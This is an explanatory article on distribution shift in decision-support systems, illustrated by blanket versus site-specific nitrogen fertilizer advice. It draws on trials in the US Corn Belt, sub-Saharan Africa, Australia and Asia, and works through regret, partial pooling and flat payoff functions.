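# Distribution shift in AI decision support across different physical sites: lessons from blanket and site-specific farm advice

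## What is distribution shift, and why study it through farm advice?

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions people build a decision-support system on and the conditions they use it in. A decision-support system is a formula or computer model that takes facts about a case and recommends an action, such as a dose for a patient or an amount of fertilizer for a field. Its developers work from records of particular places. In other places the patients or soils differ, and the recommendation may be wrong even though it looks just as precise. This problem affects both neural networks and simple arithmetic formulas, and farm advisers have faced it in formulas for decades.

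Many American universities with farm advisory services used to recommend nitrogen for corn by multiplying the field's expected yield by a factor such as 1.2 pounds of nitrogen per bushel, then adjusting for the previous crop. Nafziger, Sawyer and colleagues (2022), in *The MRTN approach to making nitrogen rate recommendations*, compared this rule with ten years of trials in Illinois. On the prairie soils of the centre and north, corn after soybean yielded 197 bushels an acre and needed 133 pounds of nitrogen. In the south it yielded only 144 bushels and needed 155 pounds. The rule would have recommended about 65 pounds too much in the centre and north and 20 pounds too little in the south, apparently after deducting about 40 pounds for the soybean crop. The bigger crop needed less fertilizer because prairie soils hold more organic matter, which releases nitrogen as it decays, and the conditions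 that favour a big crop also favour that release.

Suppose an adviser had only the northern trials. A rule that fits their average exactly is 133 ÷ 197, or 0.675 pounds of fertilizer nitrogen per bushel. In the south, the same rule gives 97 pounds for a 144-bushel crop, which is 58 pounds too little, and the farmer could not tell this from the calculation.

### Sites, policies and two kinds of shift

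A *site* is a physical place where someone applies the advice, such as a field, a farm, or a hospital. A *policy* is a rule that turns what its user knows about a site into a recommended action. The yield formula is a policy with two inputs, expected yield and previous crop.

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of measured site features changes while the response at given features stays the same. In Wisconsin, for instance, the best nitrogen rate is lower on unirrigated sand than on other soils because water runs short before nitrogen does, so advisers sort soils into groups. An average rate from trials on loam would be too high for a county of unirrigated sand, even though each type of soil responds as it did before. A policy that uses soil type as an input would still work there, provided the trials had included enough sand.

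In a *response shift*, the same action has a different effect even at sites with the same measured features. Two fields may share a soil type and cropping history, but if one holds far more nitrate left over from the previous season, the same 100 pounds of fertilizer will add much less grain there. North Dakota State University's *Soil Fertility Recommendations for Corn* reports a poor relationship between nitrogen rate and relative yield in any analysis that leaves out soil nitrate and the previous crop's contribution. Once the adviser tests for nitrate, it becomes a measured feature, and the response shift becomes a covariate shift. The distinction therefore depends partly on what the system measures. A covariate shift can be detected by comparing the inputs at the old and new sites, but a response shift is harder to spot because the inputs look normal and the change appears only in the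 harvest.

The *support* of a policy is the range of conditions its training data cover. Few systems come with a plain statement of where they apply, but NDSU's nitrogen calculators do. North Dakota's corn advice is based on 90 trials in the state between 2010 and 2021, with some from neighbouring areas. NDSU therefore restricts the calculators to growers and consultants in North Dakota, but says the corn calculator might also be useful in northwest Minnesota, the northernmost counties of South Dakota and southern Manitoba, because it uses data from those places.

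Trials cover a limited range of doses as well as a limited set of places. Clark, Kovacs and Bly (2023), in *Updating Corn Nitrogen Fertilizer Rate Recommendations in South Dakota*, ran 45 trials with nitrogen rates from 0 to 200 pounds an acre. Where yield had not levelled off by the highest rate in the trial, they recorded that rate as the best one. The true best rate for such a field may be higher than any rate tested there.

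### The yield response curve

To say how wrong a recommendation is, one needs the *yield response curve*: yield as a function of the amount of fertilizer applied. It usually climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Let y(x) be the yield in bushels an acre at x pounds of nitrogen, p the price of a bushel and c the price of a pound of nitrogen. Leaving out costs that do not depend on nitrogen, profit is

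p·y(x) − c·x.

Profit peaks where its slope is zero, which gives

p·y′(x) = c.

At that point, the last pound of nitrogen adds just enough grain to cover its cost. Agronomists call this rate the *economic optimum nitrogen rate*, or EONR. Dividing by p gives y′(x) = c/p, so the EONR depends on the two prices only through their ratio.

Suppose a field yields y(x) = 100 + x − 0.0025x² bushels of corn with x pounds of nitrogen, up to 200 pounds, and the yield stays at 200 bushels beyond that. Corn sells at $5 a bushel and nitrogen costs $0.50 a pound, so the ratio of nitrogen price to corn price is 0.1. The economically optimal nitrogen rate (EONR) is where the slope of the curve, 1 − 0.005x, equals this ratio, which is at 180 pounds. If the price of nitrogen doubles, the EONR falls to 160 pounds, even though the soil and crop are the same.

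*Regret* is the profit lost by following a recommendation instead of taking the best action for that site and season. On the curved part of this field's response, regret equals 0.0125 × (x − 180)² dollars an acre. Beyond 200 pounds, extra nitrogen adds no grain, and each further pound costs 50 cents.

| Nitrogen (lb/acre) | Yield (bu/acre) | Profit ($/acre) | Regret ($/acre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 405 |
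| 122 (58 too little) | 184.8 | 863 | 42 |
| 180 (the EONR) | 199 | 905 | 0 |
| 200 (highest yield) | 200 | 900 | 5 |
| 245 (65 too much) | 200 | 877.50 | 27.50 |

The second and last rows use the two large Illinois errors, the shortfall from using the northern rule outside its region and the excess from the old formula. The shortfall costs more even though it is fewer pounds, so a farmer who is unsure of the optimum has a reason to choose a higher rate. The curve is nearly flat near its top, so a rate within 9 pounds of the optimum loses at most about a dollar an acre. These figures count only the farmer's money, not the nitrogen that escapes into water and air.

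On a real field, a grower can establish the EONR only after harvest, by comparing plots at several rates, and the result holds for that part of the field in that year (Ferguson, Balboa and colleagues, 2025, *Nitrogen for Corn*). In their example from a Nebraska research field in 2002, the EONR ranged from 82 to 152 pounds depending on the price ratio, while yield at the optimum ranged only from 248 to 256 bushels. A different fertilizer, application date or weather pattern would have given different figures.

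Advisers must recommend a fertilizer rate before the season starts. A *blanket recommendation* is one rate for a whole region or country. A *site-specific recommendation* is a rate that an adviser or a program calculates for one field from that field's measurements or history. *Co-benefits of nutrient management tailored to smallholder agriculture* (Chivenge, Saito and colleagues, 2021) describes a site-specific method that researchers developed for Asian cereal farms in the 1990s. The method subtracts the yield the field would produce without added nitrogen from the farmer's target yield, then divides the difference by the extra grain that each kilogram of nitrogen produces. If the target is 6 tonnes per hectare, the yield without added nitrogen is 4 tonnes, and each kilogram of nitrogen adds 17 kilograms of grain, the field needs about 118 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare.

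Across 284 trials in central Illinois, all at the same price ratio, Nafziger and colleagues report EONRs from 42 to 276 pounds, so any blanket rate must miss the optimum by more than 100 pounds in some fields and seasons. J-PAL's *Rates of Return to Fertilizer*, which summarizes field experiments by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Kremer and Jonathan Robinson, reports that the Kenyan agriculture ministry's official recommendation was unprofitable for the average farmer in the sample, although the right quantity of fertilizer could be very profitable. But a wide spread of optimum rates does not show that anyone can predict the rate each field needs, because that depends on why the fields differ.

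### How differently neighbouring farms respond

Two sets of trials on small African farms give the clearest picture of the spread. Vanlauwe, Coe and Giller (2016), in *Beyond Averages*, analysed 77 farms growing maize in western Kenya and 71 growing beans in eastern Rwanda. Each farm had two adjacent plots, randomly assigned to receive either fertilizer or no inputs. Every fertilized maize plot received the same mixture of nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and sulphur, so the trials show what happens when many farms follow one blanket recommendation.

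On average, fertilizer raised maize yields from 2.0 to 3.6 tonnes a hectare (a tonne a hectare is about 16 bushels of corn an acre) and bean yields from 0.7 to 1.1 tonnes. Both gains were highly statistically significant, and a conventional report would have included only these results. But only 6 of the 77 maize farms had a gain within 10% of the mean gain. A tenth of the maize farms gained more than 4 tonnes a hectare, while another tenth harvested less with fertilizer than without. Among the bean farms, 6% had gains close to the mean, and 14% had lower yields with fertilizer.

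Location explained part of this. Vanlauwe and colleagues report that fertilizer added 549 kilograms of beans per hectare in Rwanda's Umutara district and 97 in Bugesera, where nearly a third of the fields showed a loss. They were rightly unsatisfied with this explanation, because knowing that two districts differ doesn't help predict what will happen in a third. Even within Bugesera, some farms responded strongly.

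Soil fertility varies even within a single farm. In *Within-farm soil fertility gradients affect response of maize to fertilizer application*, Vanlauwe, Tittonell and Mukalama (2006) found that total soil nitrogen on 18 farms in western Kenya fell from 1.30 grams per kilogram in the fields nearest the homestead to 1.06 in the most remote ones. A district map, or even a village map, would miss such a gradient.

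Most of the spread in gains between the maize farms is real, by Vanlauwe and colleagues' estimate. Two plots on the same farm can differ by luck, because one has a patch of weeds or a wetter corner, and with only one pair of plots per farm, that difference becomes part of the measured gain. They calculated that even if identical plots in one field varied by 30%, the estimated gains should shrink by only 22%.

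There is more reason to doubt the extremes. *Quantifying the prevalence of (non)-response to fertilizers in sub-Saharan Africa* (Nziguheba, van Heerwaarden and Vanlauwe, 2021) pooled 41 sets of on-farm trials from 11 countries. In the uncorrected data, 4.9% of cereal fields gained nothing or lost yield. Correcting for typical differences between plots reduced that share to 0.9%, and a second method, which estimated those differences from the trials themselves, reduced it to zero. For legumes, the uncorrected share was 17%, and the two methods gave 7.4% and 15.9%. One cereal study still had a share of failures clearly above zero after correction. It came from Kenya in 2004, the year of the maize trials above, and may well be the same data. The Kenyan losses are therefore probably not all due to chance, but they are a poor guide to the rest of the continent.

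Agronomists call soils *non-responsive* when a standard application brings no substantial gain. These soils come in two forms that call for opposite advice. Some are so degraded that the crop cannot use the nutrients, and others are already so fertile that it does not need them. Both appear in the paired trials. Maize gained little on farms where the unfertilized plot yielded least, gained fairly steadily up to unfertilized yields of about 3 tonnes, and then gained less and less until the effect vanished. Beans showed no gain on the poorest plots. Part of the decline on the most fertile farms may be an artefact, because an unfertilized plot that did well by luck makes a farm look both fertile and unresponsive. On the poorest farms the same artefact exaggerates the gains, so the weak response there is more convincing.

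Ichami, Shepherd and colleagues (2019), in *Fertilizer response and nitrogen use efficiency in African smallholder maize farms*, classed 72% of their non-responsive soils as fertile. But they counted a soil as fertile if it yielded more than 1.1 tonnes without fertilizer, a low threshold given that unfertilized plots in the Kenyan trials averaged 2.0 tonnes.

A farmer who has paid for fertilizer needs more than a slight gain in yield. Roobroeck, Palm and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing and understanding non-responsiveness of maize and soybean to fertilizer applications*, therefore counted the maize fields that gained less than half a tonne a hectare. They found 14% in their Tanzanian area, 15% in Kenya, 34% in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 55% in Nigeria. These are not national estimates, because they chose areas where the problem had already been reported. When they repeated the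 trials on the same farms in a second season, some fields changed from non-responsive to responsive or the reverse, so the label depends partly on the season.

When Nziguheba and colleagues tried to predict the response from maps of climate and topsoil, they accounted for only 0.5% of its variation in cereals and 4% in legumes. This is the most uncomfortable result for anyone designing a policy, because two farms could look the same on every map and respond quite differently. That amounts to response shift between neighbours. Better measurements may explain some of the variation, though no soil test can measure next month's rain. *Understanding variability in crop response to fertilizer and amendments in sub-Saharan Africa* (Kihara, Nziguheba and colleagues, 2016) reports that low manganese, copper and boron most strikingly distinguished the poor non-responsive fields. An adviser who tests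 only for nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium would miss these deficiencies.

### What makes farming a useful case, and where it misleads

In farming, researchers can compare hundreds of sites that received the same action with adjacent plots that did not, which is seldom possible in studies of decision support in hospitals or offices. They can repeat the comparison every season, and they can weigh the harvest and price it to measure regret in dollars. Farmers are also free to refuse the advice, and what they do with it is itself evidence. A farmer who doubts a recommendation can lay out a *test strip*, a part of the field that gets a different rate. This lets the farmer compare two rates in one field at the same time, as a doctor cannot do with two doses in one patient, and see at harvest what the recommendation gained or lost.

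The comparison has weak points. Feedback is slow, with one or two harvests a year, and the weather can obscure the signal. For example, the 2018 trials alone raised the recommended rate for southern Illinois by more than 10 pounds. Trial fields are also seldom a fair sample of farms. Colonial governments in Africa put their research stations on the better soils, and one Nigerian project supplied more than half of the legume fields in the 41 pooled trial sets.

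Fertilizer is also a continuous dose, and profit changes little near the best rate, so a modest error, such as 9 pounds an acre, loses the grower little money. Many other decisions lack this margin for error. A hospital system that recommends whether to operate must choose yes or no, so a shift in conditions like one that costs a corn grower a dollar could reverse its recommendation.

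## When does tailored advice beat one recommendation for everyone?

Tailored advice beats a single recommendation when its errors are smaller than the real differences between sites by enough to cover the cost of the extra measurements and work. Even when fields in a region need very different amounts of nitrogen, they can do better with one rate if nobody can predict how much each field needs.

### Comparing the regrets

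Let x* be a field's economic optimum rate. The profit curve is level at x*, so the profit lost through a small error depends on how sharply the curve bends there:

regret ≈ ½κ(x − x*)².

The curvature κ (kappa) is the rate at which the slope of the profit curve falls as the dose rises. For the example field with yield 100 + x − 0.0025x² and corn at $5 a bushel, κ is 5 × 0.005 = 0.025. The field's regret formula multiplies half of that, 0.0125, by the square of the dose error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

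Now take a region of fields with the same curvature but different optima. A blanket rate misses each field by a different amount, and the average squared miss is smallest when the rate equals the mean of the optima. That smallest value is the variance of the optima, so the best blanket rate has an average regret of

½κ·Var(x*).

A tailored rate misses each field by the error in that field's estimate. Its average regret is ½κ times the mean squared error (MSE) of the estimates. If tailoring costs C dollars an acre, it pays only when

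½κ·[Var(x*) − MSE] > C.

Suppose the optima average 140 pounds an acre with a standard deviation of 40, and the estimate for a single field typically misses by 60. The blanket rate costs 0.0125 × 1,600 = $20 an acre in regret, and the tailored rate costs 0.0125 × 3,600 = $45, before the cost of soil tests. If tailoring costs $10 an acre, the typical error would have to fall below 28 pounds for it to beat the blanket rate. In a region where the optima have a standard deviation below 28 pounds, even perfect estimates would not recover the $10.

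### Partial pooling

An adviser can also follow the estimate part of the way. *Partial pooling* combines a site's own estimate, e, with the regional mean, m:

recommended rate = m + w(e − m),

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true optima and σ the typical error of an estimate. If the errors average zero and have no connection with the true optima, the mean squared error of the recommended rate is

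w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ².

The first term is the noise that the adviser lets in, and the second is the real difference between fields that the adviser ignores. Their sum is smallest when

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

In the example, w is 1,600/5,200, or about 0.31, so a field with an estimate of 220 pounds gets a recommendation of 165. Average regret falls to $13.85, 31% below the blanket rate's, even though the same soil test more than doubled regret when the adviser took it literally. The saving is still only $6.15 an acre, too little to cover a cost of $10.

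The weight equals the share of regret saved because both are the squared correlation between the estimates and the true optima. Queiroz, Perrin and colleagues (2023), in *An Expected Value of Sample Information (EVSI) Approach for Estimating the Payoff*, derive an equivalent formula for varying the rate within a field. They applied it to ten cornfields, nine in Illinois and one in Ohio, where researchers had randomly assigned nitrogen rates to 7,294 small cells. As a signal, they used the soil's electrical conductivity, which is cheap to map and may reflect texture and drainage. Using it to set each cell's rate would gain $1.81 an acre but cost about $10. They roughly calculate that setting one rate per field, instead of one for all ten, would gain $0.82.

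The gain grows with the square of the correlation between the signal and the optimum, so a correlation about 2.35 times as high would raise the gain to $10. Queiroz and colleagues say a more sharply curved yield response would also help, but their own formula gives the opposite result, because a sharper curve brings the optima closer together unless something else keeps them apart.

Gains on other land may be slightly lower or several times higher. Babcock and Pautsch modelled 12 Iowa counties in 1998 and found gains of $1.52 to $7.43 an acre before the cost of tailoring. Whether tailoring pays there depends almost entirely on how much it costs a farmer to vary the rate.

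### When the weight comes from somewhere else

The weight of 0.31 depends on how much fields vary in the region it came from and how far off the estimates are there. Both may differ elsewhere. The table gives the average regret in dollars per acre for the original region, for a field that needs 120 pounds more than the regional mean, and for a region where the soil test is half as accurate.

| Policy | Original region | Field needing 120 lb more | Region with a typical error of 120 lb |
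|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket rate of 140 lb | 20.00 | 180.00 | 20.00 |
| Site estimate followed in full | 45.00 | 45.00 | 180.00 |
| Partial pooling, weight 0.31 | 13.85 | 90.50 | 26.60 |

At the unusual field, pooling moves a fairly good estimate towards a mean that doesn't apply there, which doubles its regret. Pooling does worse than the raw estimate wherever the true optimum is more than about 82 pounds from the mean. In the original region, that would be roughly 4% of fields if the optima follow a normal distribution. In a new region where every field needs 120 pounds more, pooling would do worse on all of them.

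Where the soil test is less accurate, the inherited weight is too high, and pooling does worse than ignoring the test. The right weight there would be 0.10, with a regret of $18. Correcting this failure means trusting the local estimate less, while correcting the other means trusting it more or using a new mean. An adviser with no local harvests cannot tell which applies, so partial pooling is a weak defence against distribution shift, though a good one against noise.

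### What an adviser can know before the season

The optimum also changes from year to year. For field i in year t, it has four parts:

x*(i, t) = m + S(i) + T(t) + Z(i, t).

Here m is the long-run regional mean and S is the field's lasting difference from it. T is the shift that all fields share in a given year. Z is the site-by-year part, such as the effect of a wet spring that washes nitrate out of a sandy field but not the clay field next to it. Without a useful weather forecast, advice given before the season can account for only S, so tailoring can save at most ½κ·Var(S).

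Suppose the standard deviations are 40 pounds for S, 30 for T and 50 for Z. The blanket rate's regret is now $62.50 an acre. Perfect knowledge of every field's lasting difference would reduce it only to $42.50, about two-thirds of the original amount.

Trials from a single season mix S with Z, so a developer who used them to measure how much fields differ would put the possible saving at $51 an acre when it is really $20. The 284 central Illinois trials mix all three sources of variation. Trials over more seasons help. If the 60-pound error in the example comes from one year's trial on the field, and errors in different years are independent, averaging four years halves it to 30 pounds. The weight rises to 0.64 and the saving to $12.80, which would then cover a $10 cost if the trials themselves cost nothing.

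Measuring the crop during the season could capture some of the rest. But Queiroz and colleagues cite three economic analyses of sensors that set nitrogen rates by crop colour, and in all three, a uniform rate gave higher net returns.

In 2000, Whelan and McBratney proposed that researchers treat uniform management as the default until evidence shows that tailoring works better. Their *null hypothesis of precision agriculture* holds that yield varies so much over time, relative to the scale of a single field, that "the optimal risk aversion strategy is uniform management". Both men were open to tailoring, and simulations in Whelan's thesis, *Reconciling Continuous Soil Variation & Crop Yield*, suggested that its potential might be enormous, especially in valuable crops that need a lot of inputs.

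Nordblom, Hutchings and colleagues (2019), in *Precision N rates for dryland farming?*, quote the hypothesis and could not reject it on grain farms in northern Victoria, Australia. They ranked squares of land 90 metres wide by yield and followed them for several years. Fewer than 5% stayed in the same quarter of the ranking in four years out of five. About 6% would do so if every square landed in a random quarter each year, so past rank was no better than chance as a guide. These results concern yield, however, and the optimum nitrogen rate may be more or less steady than that. The only direct evidence on nitrogen came from trials on two farms in one season, and the results were mixed. Nordblom and colleagues also calculated that a yield gain of less than 1% would pay for variable rates, so these few trials could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

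AGDAILY describes trials that give more direct evidence against fixed zones. Weather did more than soil or landscape to determine which parts of a field responded to extra nitrogen, and the pattern changed from year to year. In the notation above, Z was large compared with S.

Bullock, Mieno and Hwang (2020), in *The value of conducting on-farm field trials using precision agriculture technology*, tested tailoring under more favourable conditions. They simulated an Illinois cornfield whose soil and slope never changed, with five nitrogen rates randomly assigned to 160 plots every year. Even after 15 years of trials, varying the rate within the field was no more profitable than using one rate, because the field was fairly uniform and there was little to gain. But a few years of trials were very profitable when the farmer used them to choose a single rate for that field instead of following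 the university's regional recommendation. Estimating one average takes far less data than estimating 160 local optima, so a farmer can profit from tailoring the rate to the whole field even when finer tailoring loses money.

Noise can also make tailoring look better than it is. *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement* (Arya, Soale and Moradi Rekabdarkolaee, 2026) uses 49 trials from eight Midwestern states, with 16 nitrogen treatments. Its procedure discards the treatments that do clearly worse in a state, then chooses the lowest nitrogen rate among those that come close to the best at each site. Regret, the shortfall from the best plot in the same block of the trial, was 18.3 bushels an acre for one treatment across the whole Midwest and 13.6 for the procedure.

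Those figures come from choosing and scoring the treatments on the same harvests. When Arya and colleagues chose treatments on three blocks of each trial and scored them on the fourth, the losses were 18.97 and 18.64 bushels, and nearly all of the advantage in yield disappeared. Picking the best treatment for each field and year from the other three blocks, with that season's harvest already known, lost 19.5 bushels, slightly more than the single treatment. All of these losses are overstated because they are measured against the best of up to 16 plots, which is partly a lucky one. The procedure used 192 pounds of nitrogen, compared with 250 for the single treatment. But the single treatment was the one with the highest yield, whatever its cost, and a blanket rate chosen for profit would probably have used less nitrogen too.

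The trials also show that predicting yield differs from recommending a rate. A model with a separate average for each site explained 69% of the variation in yield, the most of any model tried, yet its advice lost 24.6 bushels on the held-out blocks. Such a model can identify which fields yield well without accurately estimating how much another 40 pounds would add.

### Flat payoff functions

A low value of κ weakens the case for tailoring even when the estimates are good. Economists call a profit curve with a broad, nearly level top a *flat payoff function*. The Australian economist David Pannell gives an example from liming acid soils in post 88 of *Pannell Discussions* (2006). The best rate was 2.7 tonnes a hectare, but any rate from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes came within 5% of the maximum payoff. He also recalls a 1975 debate in which a researcher named Jardine reported that agronomists met such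 curves with "complete disbelief, blank incomprehension, incipient terror", and an economist replied that his profession had always known about them.

Pannell (2006) argues in *Flat Earth Economics* that flat payoffs often give decision makers a wide margin for error, which also affects the value of information for refining decisions. The regret comparison shows why, since halving κ halves both the blanket rate's regret and the gain from tailoring but doesn't change the cost C. Gandorfer and Meyer-Aurich likewise use flat payoffs to explain why site-specific fertilizer often brings farmers little advantage.

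The argument is sound near the optimum, but a return within 5% of the maximum can still mean losing a good deal of money. On the example field, a shortfall of 60 pounds costs $45 an acre, which is 5% of the $905 maximum and more than four times a $10 tailoring cost. The farmer also has to pay for seed, machinery and land out of the $905, so the loss is a larger share of what the farmer keeps.

Large errors do matter, and Pannell would agree, since he calls 2 to 4 tonnes of lime vastly better than none. If optima follow a normal distribution, the 13% of fields furthest from the mean account for about half of the blanket rate's regret. An adviser who can recognize those fields and tailor advice only for them could get much of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. Shortfalls matter most, because the squared formula overstates the loss from a large excess. It gives $53 for the 65-pound excess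 that actually cost $27.50. Ontario research cited by Nordblom and colleagues likewise found that farmers had good reason to exceed the recommended rate.

Rogers, Ancev and Whelan (2015), in *Flat earth economics and site-specific crop management*, replied to Pannell with data from nine Australian fields. They measured flatness as the area between the profit curve and a horizontal line through its peak, divided by the area of the rectangle beneath that line. A value near zero means a flat curve. For phosphorus, one wheat field scored 0.08 as a whole but 0.32 in the larger of its two zones. Other fields had flat curves throughout.

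This shows that a flat average can hide places where the dose matters, but not that using different doses would raise profit. If two zones have sharply curved profits but the same optimum, one rate suits both. Nordblom and colleagues describe a better measure, proposed by Pannell and others in 2018, which is the spread in the slopes of the zones' profit curves at the best uniform rate. Near a zone's optimum, that slope is κ(x* − x), so it is large only where the curve bends sharply and the uniform rate is far from the optimum. In hypothetical examples, the spread had a correlation of 0.93 with the relative benefit of tailoring.

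Pollution is another reason to tailor advice when the harm differs between sites, as it does near a river, or when it grows faster than the surplus nitrogen. Arya and colleagues cite evidence that emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, do grow in this way. Rogers and colleagues added a charge for surplus nitrogen to their analysis of one barley field, and its curvature score rose from 0.31 to 0.41 at one Australian dollar a kilogram and to 0.49 at three. They assumed that all the surplus might escape, which they acknowledge could overstate the damage. It is also a problem to infer from this result that rates should vary by site, because a constant charge on each pound applied works like a higher fertilizer price. It lowers the optimum but leaves κ unchanged, so it supports a lower rate everywhere, not a different rate in each place.

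A curve can also be flat because the farmer is varying the wrong input. If a crop lacks boron, extra nitrogen adds little grain, and the nitrogen curve doesn't show how much boron would add. The poor African fields that were short of manganese, copper and boron may be examples of this. ½κ·Var(x*) doesn't include the gain from finding such a deficiency, because it only compares doses of a single nutrient.

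Measuring more nutrients does not guarantee a gain. In *Site-specific Versus Whole-field Fertility and Lime Management in Michigan Soybeans and Corn*, Swinton, Jones and colleagues (2002) varied phosphorus, potassium and lime together on four working fields, hoping to spread the cost of soil sampling over several inputs. They randomly assigned strips to tailored or whole-field rates. After four years, the tailored strips had yielded no more, cost significantly more and made no more profit. Both treatments used the state university's standard formulas to turn soil tests into doses, so the tailored rates accounted for differences in the soil tests but not for differences in how the crop responded at the same test result.

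## How accurate have site-specific recommendations been in field trials?

In field trials, site-specific recommendations have usually done better than farmers' existing practice. They have seldom predicted a field's optimum rate well, and there is little evidence that they beat a uniform rate chosen with the same care.

Ethiopia originally recommended one rate for every farm and has spent decades trying to replace it. Universities in the American Corn Belt, by contrast, started with a formula for each field, and most of them gave it up, many in favour of regional averages.

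*Evolution of soil fertility research and development in Ethiopia* (Erkossa, Laekemariam and colleagues, 2022) traces the Ethiopian advice to a soil survey in the late 1950s, which found widespread shortages of nitrogen and phosphorus. Nationwide trials in the early 1970s led to a recommendation of 64 kilograms of nitrogen and 20 of phosphorus per hectare for every crop on every soil. Those amounts come from 100 kilograms each of urea and diammonium phosphate, the only two fertilizers the country imported, so convenience probably influenced the figures. In the 1980s, trials on a wider range of soils and climates produced recommendations of 30 to 138 kilograms of nitrogen and 0 to 50 of phosphorus per hectare. Research stations also worked out rates for particular soils and crops, but mostly for the land around them, and made little effort to extend the results.

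From 1980 to 2010, Ethiopian fertilizer use grew fivefold, but cereal yields grew by only 10%. Erkossa and colleagues partly blame the lack of site-specific advice, but they also list erosion, acid soils and shortages of other nutrients. Most smallholders used no fertilizer, and the rest used much less than the blanket rate on average. The national figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the blanket rate would have worked.

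In 2011 the Ethiopian government began a new soil survey, whose maps showed shortages of sulphur, zinc, boron and other nutrients. It then imported matching fertilizer blends and set up factories to make them. Trials of the blends have given mixed results, and many soil scientists sharply criticize their widespread use without proper validation. The maps class a soil as deficient if its test result falls below a critical limit. Although the advice became more local, part of the evidence for it became less local, because the surveyors took these limits from the literature rather than from trials of how Ethiopian crops respond. A review of such limits, *Options to reduce ranges in critical soil nutrient levels* (2024), calls for well-documented field experiments and standard methods to narrow their ranges.

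The Corn Belt's old yield formula, 1.2 pounds of nitrogen per bushel of expected corn, was site-specific because it used each field's expected yield. Researchers repeatedly found that it predicted the optimum nitrogen rate poorly. Many states first tried changing the coefficients, then most of the region's universities dropped the formula in the 1990s and early 2000s. Many farmers still use it because it is simple, according to Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2020), in *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools' performance across eight US midwest corn belt states*.

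Several states replaced it with *Maximum Return to Nitrogen*, or MRTN. Researchers fit a yield response curve to each trial in a region, keeping corn after corn separate from corn after soybean. They calculate the profit at each nitrogen rate on each curve, average it over all the trials, and recommend the rate with the highest average. A free online calculator repeats the calculation with the prices a farmer enters. The MRTN rate is the blanket rate with the smallest average regret over those trials, but it doesn't account for the particular field's soil or the season's weather.

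### Trials against farmers' practice

The largest body of evidence for tailoring comes mainly from Asia. Chivenge and colleagues pooled 61 papers from 11 countries, two-thirds on rice and the rest on wheat and maize. Each paper compared the site-specific method with farmers' usual practice in the same fields. Site-specific plots yielded 12% more grain with 10% less nitrogen. Profit, measured as crop value minus fertilizer cost, rose by 15%, or about $140 a hectare.

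The two sets of plots differed in more than the amount of nitrogen:

| Average over all three crops | Farmers' practice | Site-specific plots |
|---|---|---|
| Grain yield (t/ha) | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | 143 | 125 |
| Number of nitrogen applications | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Phosphorus (kg/ha) | 25 | 24 |
| Potassium (kg/ha) | 39 | 54 |

The contrast was even greater in wheat, where potassium rose from 16 to 53 kilograms. Advising every wheat farmer by leaflet to use more potassium and spread the nitrogen over one more application might have produced much of the same gain.

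The gain over farmers' practice combines what farmers would gain from a good uniform recommendation with what they would gain on top of that from a rate fitted to the field. The meta-analysis measures only the total, because Chivenge and colleagues left out comparisons with blanket and soil-test recommendations. The tailored plots mostly received less nitrogen than under farmers' practice in China, where farmers apply a great deal of it, and often received more in Africa and South Asia. One blanket rate for each region could also achieve these sensible adjustments.

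The 12% is probably somewhat too high. When Chivenge and colleagues plotted the results by size of study, the plot was lopsided, which suggests that some less favourable results were never published. They gave more weight to studies with more replicates, which limits the influence of small studies but cannot make up for the missing ones. They also cite a few assessments covering thousands of farmers, with yield gains from 2% to 17%. The benefit over usual practice is therefore likely to be real, but nobody can tell from these trials how much of it comes from tailoring.

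### Nutrient Expert against a blanket rate

Rurinda, Zingore and colleagues (2020), in *Science-based decision support for formulating crop fertilizer recommendations in sub-Saharan Africa*, made the missing comparison for maize. They tested Nutrient Expert, a computer and phone program that uses the same target-yield calculation as the Asian method. To calibrate it, they ran more than 700 *omission trials* in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania. In an omission trial, one plot receives all the main nutrients and each of several others receives all but one, so the difference in yield shows how much the omitted nutrient matters.

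An adviser can use the program without a laboratory by asking about the farmer's usual yield, the risk of drought or flooding, the colour and texture of the soil, past use of manure and fertilizer, and the previous crop. The program uses the answers to rate the soil's supply of each nutrient as low, average or high. It then estimates the yield without adding that nutrient from the 25th percentile, median or 75th percentile of yields in the omission trials, respectively.

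Between 2016 and 2018, Rurinda and colleagues ran 368 further trials with four plots each. One plot followed Nutrient Expert, one followed a soil test, one followed the official blanket rate, and the fourth received no fertilizer. Maize yields did not differ significantly among the three kinds of advice in any of the countries. For nitrogen, this is unsurprising given the rates in the table, which shows the median in kilograms per hectare, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

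| Country | Nutrient Expert | Soil test | Blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 110 (60–120) | 123 (20–153) | 120 |
| Ethiopia | 120 (120–130) | 120 (120–120) | 111 (92–111) |
| Tanzania | 100 (100–110) | 102 (81–118) | 100 |

In Ethiopia and Tanzania, the program's nitrogen rates varied by only 10 kilograms between fields, so the trials there compared one nearly uniform rate with another. Yet the fields responded very differently to nitrogen. Around Jimma and Bako in western Ethiopia, it added less than 2.4 tonnes of maize in a quarter of the omission trials and more than 5.3 tonnes in another quarter.

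The program's recommended nitrogen rates may have varied so little because of how it calculates them. It divides the yield that nitrogen is expected to add by the grain produced per kilogram of nitrogen, and Rurinda and colleagues took both figures from omission trials that each tested only one nitrogen rate. If 120 kilograms of nitrogen add 2,400 kilograms of grain, the efficiency is 20 kilograms of grain per kilogram of nitrogen, and 2,400 divided by 20 is 120. Where nitrogen adds twice as much grain, the measured efficiency also doubles, so the calculation still gives 120. All the Ethiopian omission trials used 120 kilograms, which is also the program's median rate there. Trials with only one nitrogen rate cannot show whether 80 kilograms would have been enough.

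The savings came from phosphorus and potassium. In Nigeria, the program's median potassium rate was 12 kilograms, compared with 36 from the soil test and 50 in the blanket recommendation. Farmers following the program would have spent $77 a hectare less on fertilizer than under the blanket rate. They would have been only $30 better off because they would also have harvested about $47 less grain, although the difference in yield was not statistically significant. The program earned 97% as much as soil testing and was more profitable in 46% of cases. That comparison leaves out the cost of the soil tests, and including it would favour the program.

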